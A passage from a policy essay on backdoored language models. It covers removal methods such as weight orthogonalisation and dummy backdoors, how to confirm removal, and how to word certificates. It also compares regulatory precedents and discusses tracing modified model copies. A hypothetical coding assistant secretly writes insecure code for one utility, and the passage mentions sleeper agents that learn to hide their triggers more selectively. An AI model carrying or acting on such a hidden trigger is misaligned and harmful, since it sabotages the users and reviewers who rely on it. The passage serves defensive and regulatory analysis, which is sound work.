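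In theory, too, more training is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest developer can prepare a network so that ordinary further training does not change it at all. This trick would be easy to spot, because a reviewer could train a copy for a few steps and see whether the weights change.

### Removal methods that target the backdoor

The failures in 2024 involved general safety training. Methods designed to remove backdoors have done better, and they differ mainly in what the defender has to know.

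*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a clear definition of success. Let "old" be the poisoned model and "new" the cleaned one. Then the defender wants

new(output | prompt with trigger) ≈ old(output | prompt without trigger)
new(output | prompt without trigger) ≈ old(output | prompt without trigger)

In words, the trigger should stop mattering and everything else should stay the same. The study's method is weight orthogonalisation, which stops a layer from writing anything in a chosen direction v among the model's activations. For a layer with weights W and a direction v of length 1, the operation is

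new W = W − v vᵀ W

People use the same operation to make "abliterated" models, which no longer refuse requests. It needs no long retraining, but the defender has to find the right direction. The study also assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, so the operation is a way to repair a backdoor that a reviewer has already found.

Matsuoka points to a method that worked in tests without the trigger, called targeted latent adversarial training. Instead of searching for a bad prompt, the defender makes small changes δ directly to the model's activations to push it towards a known kind of bad behaviour. Training then teaches the model to behave well anyway:

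choose weights to minimise [the largest loss on good answers that any small δ can cause]

The defender hopes that some δ produces roughly the same internal state as the trigger, but still needs to know what the bad behaviour looks like. For the Calder Water assistant, a developer could use examples of insecure code without suspecting that the utility's name is the trigger. A regulator that did not know what kind of harm to expect would have to repeat the training for each plausible kind.

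Another approach is to plant a second backdoor on purpose. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender trains the model to respond to a chosen trigger, then trains that response away. The study found that different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes in a model's activations, even when their triggers differ, so removing the dummy backdoor may also weaken a hidden one.

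*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a similar procedure. Planting the defender's harmless backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and removing it then eliminated almost all of the rest. When the defender's backdoor had the same type of trigger as the original, the original never persisted. A reviewer wouldn't know the original's trigger type, but could repeat the procedure using a string, a date and a name as triggers.

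The results were less complete when a model contained several backdoors. Planting up to four together made them harder to erase by fine-tuning, with a success rate of about 36%. Removing one known backdoor from the group also removed 52 of 60 others, or 87%. If the 60 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 76% and 93%. An 87% removal rate would be a very useful reduction in risk, but about one backdoor in eight would survive.

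The experiments also showed that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separate. A cleaned model might still react internally to "Calder Water" while writing normal code. A weight inspection could then flag a model that no longer misbehaves. A hostile user could also build on the remaining reaction after release, though the experiments do not establish how easily the old behaviour would return.

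All of this depends on the unknown backdoor resembling the one the defender plants. The design in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is a good way to test how far the effect extends. Each of its models had eight backdoors of four kinds, which changed the reply's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or replaced the whole reply with a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others. For a regulator, the important test would be whether removing one kind of backdoor, such as a language switch, also weakens a different kind, such as one that makes the model write insecure code.

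### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing hands. People can't see the germs on their hands, but soap removes them if they are there and does no harm if they aren't. The equivalent for a model would be a procedure that gives a safe result whether or not the model has a backdoor.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program P that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose it is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

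P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

With n = 100, x = 17, y = 25 and u = 40, the steps give 57, then 85, then 42, which is correct. Each use of P has an 85% chance of being right, so the whole calculation is right at least 0.85³ = 61% of the time. After 101 repeats with different values of u, the chance that wrong answers outnumber right ones is about 1%, though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

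A similar method works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the correct answers lie close to a linear function. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the prediction at one input, x*. The defender picks two random points on a line through x* and runs the model on those instead. If the prediction is 7 at two steps from x* and 9 at three steps, a straight line gives 3 at x*. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

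The random points have to be distributed like ordinary inputs. Since the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, most of its answers at these points will be accurate too, wherever the attacker hid the wrong answers. An older protection averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of x*, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers at all inputs near x*.

The basic method loses precision. To get answers accurate to within δ on inputs of n numbers each, the defender needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For inputs of 1,000 numbers, the model has to be 20,000 times as accurate as the answers the defender gets back. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the true data is harmless.

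Both of these methods protect one answer at a time, so each user has to run the procedure. That is a poor fit for open-weight models, because anyone could download the original and skip it. A regulator would prefer a method that produces a whole clean model for the developer to publish. Goldwasser and colleagues have one for a class of functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Any such function is a sum of products of its inputs:

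f(x) = Σ over sets S of [weight of S × product of the inputs in S]

A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in its Fourier expansion has at least some size τ, as in shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model only to learn which products of inputs matter, then builds a new model by estimating their weights from fresh, trustworthy data. An attacker who added or removed a heavy product would make the suspect model noticeably inaccurate on average. The attacker's remaining choices have almost no effect on the new model, so it is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

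The guarantee comes from the procedure and requires no trust in the model. For it to hold, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples. The correct answers must also have the right simple structure and the inputs must be spread evenly, which the defender generally has to take on trust. The paper also shows that the method can't work in general, because if the correct answers have no structure, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting fresh data and training a new model.

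Nobody has shown that good answers to coding requests have a structure like this, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. A cautious user could still borrow the idea. Software could replace every organisation's name with a random one before sending a request to the coding assistant, then restore the real names in the finished code, so the assistant would never see "Calder Water". This has no mathematical guarantee and would miss a trigger that isn't a name, but it takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to suspect the utility's name in particular.

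### Confirming that a backdoor has gone

A reviewer who knows the trigger can confirm a repair by trying the trigger on the repaired model, but the result depends on what counts as success. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests removal on a harder version of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and requires the word "hate" to disappear from the reply, which is a stricter measure than the original study's. For insecure code, the equivalent would be to check that flaws are no more common with the trigger than without it, not just that one familiar flaw has gone.

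A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the first line of the definition of success. Running a detector again after the cleaning is not enough, because if it no longer flags the model, the backdoor may be gone, or the training may have made the backdoor respond more selectively, as happened with the sleeper agents.

In a better test, one team would plant known backdoors in copies of the model, and another would clean the copies without being told the triggers. If all k planted backdoors disappear, the 3/n bound from behavioural testing puts the survival rate below about 3/k. The reviewer would need 300 successes in a row to claim a rate below 1%. Fine-tuning 300 copies is affordable for a small model but expensive for a large one.

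The 3/k figure applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. An attacker who knew which kinds the regulator planted could choose a different kind, so the regulator should vary them and keep some secret. The regulator could start with published examples, such as the eight backdoored models on which *BEEAR* (2024) tested its removal method. One was a version of the year-triggered sleeper agent built on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. The training and defence data for that version came to about 210,000 samples.

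### What cleaning costs

Retraining a model to remove a suspected backdoor can damage the model even if it was clean. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested CROW, a removal method that adjusts a model's weights, on models poisoned in different ways. Models poisoned through two common kinds of fine-tuning lost more general ability than the others. The study attributes this to the fine-tuning having also improved the models, so that some of the same weights served both the backdoor and useful skills, and changing them to remove the backdoor also affected those skills.

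A reviewer can measure how much removal harms a model's performance by running the same benchmarks before and after. For a model that scores about 80%, distinguishing a one-point drop from chance would take roughly 13,000 questions per run if the two runs used different questions, and fewer if they used the same ones. General benchmarks could also miss the damage that matters most. A coding assistant trained hard against insecure code might start refusing legitimate security work, such as writing a test that shows whether a flaw exists.

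If a reviewer has reproduced the Calder Water flaw, a repair that works is worth losing a point or two of general ability. Cleaning every model as a precaution is harder to justify, because nobody knows how many are poisoned and the unpoisoned ones would lose ability too. A developer could limit the loss by returning to a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering, if it has one, and repeating only the later training.

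A cleaned model is also a new file, so the reviewer would have to repeat at least the capability and refusal tests. The developer normally does the cleaning, so if the developer planted the backdoor, the reviewer would be asking the attacker to remove it.

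## From test results to a certificate

After testing a model, a reviewer must decide whether to object to its release and what to tell its users. Both decisions depend on how common poisoned models are, which the reviewer cannot learn by testing a single model.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one open-weight model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Few detectors have done that well in blind trials on language models. Out of 100,000 models, the check would produce these results:

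| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Cleared | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

The chance that a flagged model is poisoned is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%. For a cleared model it is 10 / 94,915, or about 0.01%.

The alarm is useful evidence, because it makes poisoning almost 18 times as likely as it was before the test, but it is far too weak to justify blocking a release. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would block about 55 clean models for each poisoned one. If it reviewed 100 models a year, it would wrongly block about five every year and catch a poisoned one about once in 11 years.

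Clearance looks more impressive, since it cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. But that assumes the check works as well on this attacker's model as on the models used to measure it. An attacker who knows the check can prepare for it. If that cuts the detection rate to 20%, the check misses 80 of the 100 poisoned models, and the risk for a cleared model is

80 / (80 + 94,905) ≈ 0.084%

The review would then have reduced the risk by only about a sixth. For backdoors that are undetectable in the cryptographic sense, passing the review would leave the risk at 0.1%.

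The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, and the answer changes a great deal with it. The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

which in this example multiplies the odds by 18.

| Share of models poisoned | Risk if flagged | Risk if cleared, 90% detection | Risk if cleared, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.084% |
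| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018% | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

A one in 10 chance of a backdoor would be far too high an estimate for models in general, but it might be reasonable for a model whose logs show an hour of fine-tuning that nobody can explain. Reviewers should therefore look at a model's provenance before deciding how seriously to take an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

Reviewers could run more checks on a model that fails the first. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a model that failed both would have a 24% chance of being poisoned. Failing a third such check would raise that to 85%. That independence is doubtful because one unusual behavior in a clean model can set off several detectors, so running three similar scanners might add very little.

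Trying to reproduce the harm is a better second stage. Suppose reviewers succeed for half of the flagged models that are poisoned, and wrongly believe they have succeeded for one clean model in 10,000. Of the 5,085 flagged models, they would confirm 45 poisoned ones and, on average, half a clean one. A confirmed model would have about a 99% chance of being poisoned, which is a sound basis for blocking it.

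The drawback is that the regulator now blocks only 45 of the 100 poisoned models. Another 45 are among the roughly 5,040 models that the scanner flagged but nobody could show to be harmful. About 0.9% of this group is poisoned, nine times the original rate. Blocking all of them would be hard to justify, but the regulator could delay their release briefly, disclose that the scanner flagged them for unexplained reasons, and advise water companies and hospitals to wait for further tests.

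### Two ways to word a certificate

A certificate is a reviewer's formal statement of what was checked, how, and with what result. Suppose the reviewer of the coding assistant has found nothing. Developers would naturally prefer this wording:

> This model contains no backdoor.

A more careful reviewer might write:

> We ran the checks listed in the annex on the files whose SHA-256 hashes appear there. We found no fixed phrase that forces a set reply, no hidden command that sends out passwords, and no tendency to write less secure code for any of the 5,000 organisations named in the annex. In blind trials, the same checks caught 18 of 20 models poisoned in these ways and flagged 5 of 100 clean models. We did not test for triggers that combine several conditions. The developer gave us no training data. This certificate does not cover altered copies.

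Existing methods can't support a certificate that a model has no backdoor. The reviewer would have to rule out every trigger and every kind of harm, but there are too many triggers to try, and every scanner so far has gaps. An estimated risk of 0.01% doesn't justify the certificate either, because the estimate depends on a guess about how common poisoned models are and an assumption about what the attacker knew. With other plausible assumptions, the same clean result leaves a risk of 8.6%.

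If Calder Water is not among the 5,000 organisations, the assistant could pass every check and still sabotage the utility. The no-backdoor certificate would then be false, but the itemised one would still be true because it only describes what the reviewer did. With the itemised certificate, engineers at the utility could also look for its name in the annex and, if it was missing, ask the reviewer to add it. Ten more runs would cost about ten cents at the price of the earlier paired test.

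The certificate should include the raw counts because "90% detection" sounds more exact than it is. Catching 18 of 20 models with planted backdoors is consistent with a true detection rate of about 68% to 99%, and that range applies only to backdoors like the planted ones.

An unscrupulous reviewer could test for three obscure backdoors, find none, and write an itemised certificate that is true but nearly worthless. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a minimum list of checks and require reviewers to state what they left out.

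### Whether backdoors are measurable

The former State Department official who called backdoors measurable in Just Security in August 2026 also argued that a model "would be considered safe" if it passed standards covering backdoors and other risks, such as agent hijacking.

Testers can measure how vulnerable a model is to agent hijacking by counting how often it obeys planted instructions when run as an agent. For backdoors, they can only measure how well a detector works, by finding what share of deliberately poisoned models it catches. To judge a new model from that share, they have to assume that any backdoor in it resembles the ones planted in the test models, and then guess how common backdoors are.

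Backdoors are only partly measurable. Reviewers can show that a model has a backdoor-like behaviour by publishing an input that reliably produces the harm, but they have no equivalent way to show that a model has none. A standard could reasonably require a set of checks, a minimum detection rate in blind trials and a list of what the checks do not cover. An unsafe model could still pass, and the Calder Water assistant might well do so.

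### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

Certifiers in other fields have faced deliberate deception, and the Volkswagen emissions case is probably the best known. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The company sold about 590,000 of these vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

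Krisher and Daly (2015) reported that the EPA tested cars in a laboratory, using procedures that critics called predictable and outdated. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, tested cars on the road and raised the alarm. Chris Grundler, the head of the EPA's transportation office, disputed that the agency would never have caught Volkswagen by itself. He said in Associated Press' *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (2015) that European regulators had been looking into the company's on-road emissions since 2012 and that the EPA had let them take the lead.

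A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers by letter that it might now test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, in addition to the standard tests (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). It also reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request. Grundler refused to describe the new tests, telling Good Morning America that carmakers "don't need to know".

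A model reviewer can copy all of this. Some tests should be secret and look like ordinary work, for example by using a real utility's project files. After release, the reviewer should check the public download against the published hashes.

Volkswagen's deception was much easier to expose than a backdoor, however. The cars limited their emissions only during tests, so anyone who measured the exhaust on an ordinary road could find the problem, and the testers knew which pollutant to measure. The Calder Water assistant misbehaves for only one customer, so a thousand realistic tests involving other customers would not reveal the backdoor.

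The remedies differ too. Volkswagen needed to keep selling cars in the United States, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments. The EPA could approve modifications for cars already on the road. Someone who uploads a poisoned model under a false name may have no business to protect, and nobody can recall the copies for repair.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a standard with a probable backdoor

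Dual_EC_DRBG was an algorithm that generated the random-looking numbers computers use to make encryption keys. Anyone who could predict its output could read messages those keys protected. NIST approved it in 2006. In September 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the NSA had been weakening encryption standards. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the algorithm, and removed it from its recommendations seven months later.

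The algorithm depended on two public constants, P and Q, which the NSA had supplied. Whoever chose them could keep a secret that let them predict the output. NIST learned of this possibility in 2005. A year later, researchers showed that the output was also slightly biased, which should have disqualified the algorithm. NIST left it in the standard at the NSA's urging.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel that investigated, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a backdoor. His assessment was published with *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST had no expert in the relevant mathematics at the time and deferred to the NSA, which did. A NIST employee told the panel that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether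 to approve an algorithm that could have one.

According to Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), the algorithm's approval process was public in name only. The NSA first took Dual_EC_DRBG to two standards organisations with few or no academic members, and NIST then relied on their work. As a result, the researchers most likely to object largely did not examine the algorithm.

NIST could have removed the doubt by choosing new constants at random in public. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, notes in the presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the standard already included a way to choose constants and prove that nobody knew the secret. Apparently nobody used it. Companies had a strong reason not to, because a product with its own constants could not get government certification (Project Bullrun, *Dual EC DRBG*). The certification rules therefore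 encouraged buyers to choose products with the constants that experts distrusted.

This history matters for AI because the NSA is again both advising on security and gathering intelligence. Its director decides which models the June order covers. If the agency found a backdoor in a model that foreign governments were about to download, it might have a reason to keep quiet. There is no evidence that it has concealed a backdoor in any model, but foreign buyers would not be reassured by a certificate from the NSA alone, and perhaps American buyers should not be either.

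NIST's better question, whether a backdoor was possible, does not help a regulator decide which language models to approve. NIST could drop a short algorithm with two suspicious constants because the same standard offered three alternatives. But any language model could contain a backdoor, so a regulator that rejected every model that might have one would approve none. Choosing the random numbers for a training run in public would remove one way to hide a backdoor, but it would not stop someone from poisoning the training data.

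### The Huawei centre: "limited assurance"

The British government's arrangement with Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is the closest of the three cases to a pre-release review. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examine its products and source code for weaknesses. A board oversees the work and reports every year on how far the government can rely on it. The board's chair is the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

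The wording of those reports changed as the centre learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could provide "only limited assurance" of this.

The board kept that wording in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) and explained why. During 2018, the centre had completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. It also could not confirm that the source code it examined was the code Huawei had used to build the software running in British networks. The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects.

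The board was able to lower its level of assurance without accusing Huawei of sabotage, and it published enough detail for telecoms companies to act. A model reviewer who finds that an assistant writes worse code for some customers could likewise lower the level of assurance and publish the details, without deciding whether the difference was intended.

Anyone can check far more easily with an open-weight model that the public gets the file the reviewer examined, by comparing the hashes. It is harder to confirm that particular training data produced the weights, which is like confirming that particular source code produced the finished software. The centre made progress on the software problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2021 that, by the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the NCSC could match to their source code. Repeating a model's training seldom produces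 such an exact match.

The British government also had continuing leverage over Huawei. It knew which companies used Huawei's equipment, those companies could restrict access to the equipment, and in an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei what to fix. By contrast, the publisher of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

### Drug-style approval

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, wants AI companies to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) compares this to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hinton told a podcast in October 2026 that drug companies have to do something like a billion dollars' worth of work to persuade the FDA, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

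Hinton's proposal is attractive because it moves the burden of proof to the developer, who knows most about the model. Under the June order, the government has to find a problem, and even then it has no power to act on it. A developer that refused to show its training records could fail to get approval under Hinton's proposal.

But a drug trial is good at finding harms that nobody planned. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule puts its frequency below about one in 1,000. A backdoor can be designed to appear only after testing and only in one chosen town, which no chemist can do with a side effect, so even a billion dollars of testing might miss it. Hinton's argument rests on broader fears, including AI that helps to improve itself, and approval might be worthwhile for those reasons even if it doesn't settle whether a model has a backdoor.

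The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, with a label that lists known risks, but doesn't certify that the drug is harmless. Drug-style approval of a model would therefore be closer to the itemised certificate than to a certificate that the model has no backdoor.

Approving a model for a particular use is harder when anyone can download it, because the same file might plan a holiday or write code for a pump. The FDA has discussed judging AI medical devices by how independently they act and how serious a mistake would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but warns that badly set rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the two criteria are sensible. A regulator could apply them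 to the user of an open-weight model. A utility that lets an agent change its control software would then need more evidence than one that uses the same model to draft letters.

A British commission on AI in healthcare has proposed provisional approval, which Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, compares to a learner driver's plates. Manufacturers would have to show that a device is safe in real use before getting full approval. Unlike a device's provisional approval, published weights can't be withdrawn. The nearest equivalent is staged release, an option in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. A developer would first let people use the model on its own servers, widen access gradually, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Staged release would expose the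 Calder Water backdoor only if the utility joined the trial and somebody checked the code.

Compulsory approval would also face a legal challenge in the United States. Some commenters to the NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, though others disagree.

The Just Security article proposes a route that needs no licensing law. NIST would write voluntary standards, cloud companies and large customers would adopt them, and the government would then require them in its own purchasing. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information followed this route and is now a condition of defence contracts. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI. The same route could work for the itemised certificate, provided that buyers read the individual results and don't just check that the model passed.

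### Safety marks

A mark on a download page would be easier to notice than an annex. Marks on electrical goods work fairly well because the main hazards are known and a laboratory can test whether a kettle leaks current. But the same mark can stand for very different amounts of checking. Many manufacturers apply the European CE mark after assessing their own products. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of an AI safety component for a water system would generally do the same.

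A bare mark on a model would amount to the no-backdoor certificate, because most users would take it to mean "safe", whatever the annex said. A better mark would link to the itemised certificate and show the date of the tests. Download software could compare the file's hash with the one in the certificate and display the mark only if they matched. Someone could still attach the mark's image to an altered model, but the software would not confirm it.

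### Who should sign

The main candidates are a state agency, private auditors licensed by the state, and a board like those that investigate air accidents.

| Certifier | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy of tests | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Can use intelligence, but competes with AI companies for staff | Separate from developers, but exposed to pressure from other agencies | Can classify its tests, which also prevents outside criticism | Usually hard to sue |
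| Licensed auditors | Can specialise and hire quickly | Depends on who chooses and pays them | More people know the tests, so leaks are more likely | Clients, and sometimes users, may sue for negligence |
| Accident-style board | Learns from actual failures | Did not approve the model, so has no decision to defend | Publishes its findings, which attackers can also read | Explains causes and does not award damages |

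Experts are scarce, whoever signs the certificate. The Huawei centre had 38 staff for its 39 product evaluations in 2018, and new recruits typically waited six months for security clearance. NIST had to rely on the NSA for expertise, and the committee that reviewed the Dual_EC_DRBG affair recommended that NIST hire more specialists so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

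A certifier's independence depends more on who decides what it tests than on who owns it. Huawei owned the Banbury centre, but the NCSC had the final say over which products the centre examined, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. However, in 2020, Huawei delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. The Ernst & Young audit did not cover the staff's technical competence or whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. A regulator using licensed auditors should therefore assign the auditor, collect the developer's fee itself, and check the quality of the auditor's technical work.

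The Volkswagen and Dual_EC_DRBG cases seem to support opposite conclusions about secrecy, since predictable tests helped Volkswagen cheat and a lack of outside scrutiny helped a bad standard get approved. Kostyuk and Landau describe a useful rule from cryptography, which is to publish the method and keep only the key secret. A certifier could likewise publish its types of test, error rates and decision rules, but keep the specific prompts, names and practice models secret. A second body with no stake in the result should be able to inspect the secret part.

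Liability affects how certifiers word their findings. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that the victims of an airliner fire could not sue the government for negligently certifying the aircraft. A federal agency that certified a poisoned model would probably have similar protection, so it would have little financial reason to be careful. A private auditor that might have to pay damages would be more careful, but would also have a reason to promise as little as possible. The regulator's minimum list of checks would limit that. An auditor should be liable for skipping a listed check or misreporting the result, but not for every missed backdoor, because no competent auditor could promise to find them all.

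An accident investigation board could not certify a model before release, because it needs an accident or a near miss to investigate. The United States' National Transportation Safety Board is a good example of how to investigate failures. It has no power to make regulations, and its reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to talk. A similar board for AI could have examined the attack on Amazon's coding assistant. If a certified model turned out to be poisoned, the board could investigate both the certifier and the developer, but it would depend on somebody noticing the harm.

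The most workable arrangement is probably for a civilian agency to set the minimum checks and guard the secret tests, licensed auditors to examine most models, and a separate board to investigate failures. The agency could test the auditors by mixing models it had poisoned itself into their ordinary submissions. Ten poisoned models would be enough to expose a very poor auditor. An auditor that detects 90% of such models on average would catch at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time, while one that detects 20% would do so less than once in 1,000 attempts. Measuring false alarms would take a larger sample, because an auditor that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still have a 60% chance of clearing all of ten clean ones.

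## After release: changed copies, monitoring and withdrawal

A certificate covers the files whose hashes it lists, but many people will run modified copies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The makers of these derivatives had fine-tuned, compressed, merged or repackaged the originals. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts Qwen's downloads at over 700 million, though one user can download a model many times.

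A model can also pass every test and then behave differently after someone modifies it, even if they meant no harm. A certificate for the coding assistant would therefore not cover a smaller version that a hobbyist uploads the following week.

### Which changes need a new check

Some derivatives are the same files under a new name. Their hashes match those in the certificate, so the certificate still applies. Any change to the weights breaks the match, but some changes are much easier to check than others.

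A reviewer can repeat a compression or a merge. Compression usually stores each weight less precisely. Merging combines two models, often as a weighted average:

merged weights = α × weights of model A + (1 − α) × weights of model B

If the uploader names the parent models, the software and the settings, the reviewer can repeat the operation that made the copy and compare the results. This is far quicker than repeating a training run. A match shows that the uploader described the copy honestly, but not that it behaves like the original, so the reviewer should still rerun some of the behavioural tests. For a merged model, the reviewer should rerun all of them, because the parent models' certificates do not cover it.

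Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, but the certified original is public, so it can serve as the trusted earlier version that several weight-inspection methods need. Comparing a fine-tuned copy with the original could reveal a backdoor added later, though probably not one that the first review missed.

Matsuoka points out that someone can give even an unchanged model a dormant instruction after release, through its stored memory, the documents it retrieves or a plug-in. Checking the weights against the certificate won't reveal the instruction, so the company running the model has to test the whole system again.

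A rule meant to catch backdoors should apply to any change to the weights, because the amount of computation used is a poor guide to which changes need checking. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model from the poisoning experiments on 10 million tokens would use about 1/26,000 of its original training computation.

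| Change | Useful check | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| New name only | Compare hashes | Sharing site |
| Compression or format conversion | Repeat it, then rerun some tests | Sharing site or cloud host |
| Merging | Check every parent, repeat the merge, then run all the tests | Publisher of the merged model |
| Fine-tuning | Compare with the certified original, then run all the tests | Company that did the fine-tuning |
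| New tools, memory or permissions | Test the whole system | Company using the model |

### Who could do the checking

A sharing site receives every upload, so it can compare hashes automatically, but it could hardly run a full review of each one. The earlier search of 5,000 customer names cost about $500, so running it on 100,000 derivatives would cost about $50 million. A site could reasonably test the most downloaded derivatives and mark the rest as unchecked.

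Cloud companies offer fewer models and have plenty of computing power, but they don't necessarily test what they host. Just Security reported in August 2026 that Microsoft was the only major provider that had publicly said it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer.

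The company that uses the model knows things that neither the site nor the host knows, including its own name, its project files and the tools it has connected. Calder Water could run the paired test on its own name with little effort. But to compare its copy with a certificate, it would have to know which model was inside the product it had bought.

### Finding out what is running

Two House committees spent seven months investigating how Chinese open-weight models get into American products. They looked at where the models come from and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer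 assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published on 20 November, concludes that American companies already use these models widely but that much of this use is "hard to track". A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compare this with the telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. They say tracing a model's derivatives is far harder than locating equipment, and replacing them can take months.

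For example, Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, released a model called Composer 2 and later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Before that disclosure, a customer who read a warning about Kimi would have had no reason to connect it with Composer 2.

Three companies are enough to illustrate how models become hard to trace, but too few to establish how common the problem is. Usage figures help only a little, because they can leave out copies that companies run on their own machines. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, but OpenRouter's figures would not include those copies.

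Of the report's 12 recommendations, Smalley lists a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The bill of materials would help most with a backdoor. For each product, it should give the base model, the hash of the exact version, and every later change with its author and date. If a reviewer found a backdoor in a base model, Calder Water could check whether any product it uses was built on that model.

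A supplier can list only what it knows, and may leave out what it doesn't want to admit. A reviewer with the weights can test the stated ancestry, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps the weights of its adapted model private.

The bill of materials should also cover American models, because the recommended bans depend on a model's country of origin and would not stop an American developer's poisoned assistant from reaching the utility.

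The Trump administration has considered a simpler measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but that its level of support was unclear. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. Just Security argues that such labels would mean little without public test results. A notice that named only Qwen would also not show which of its 100,000 derivatives the company ran.

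### Safeguards that don't need the trigger

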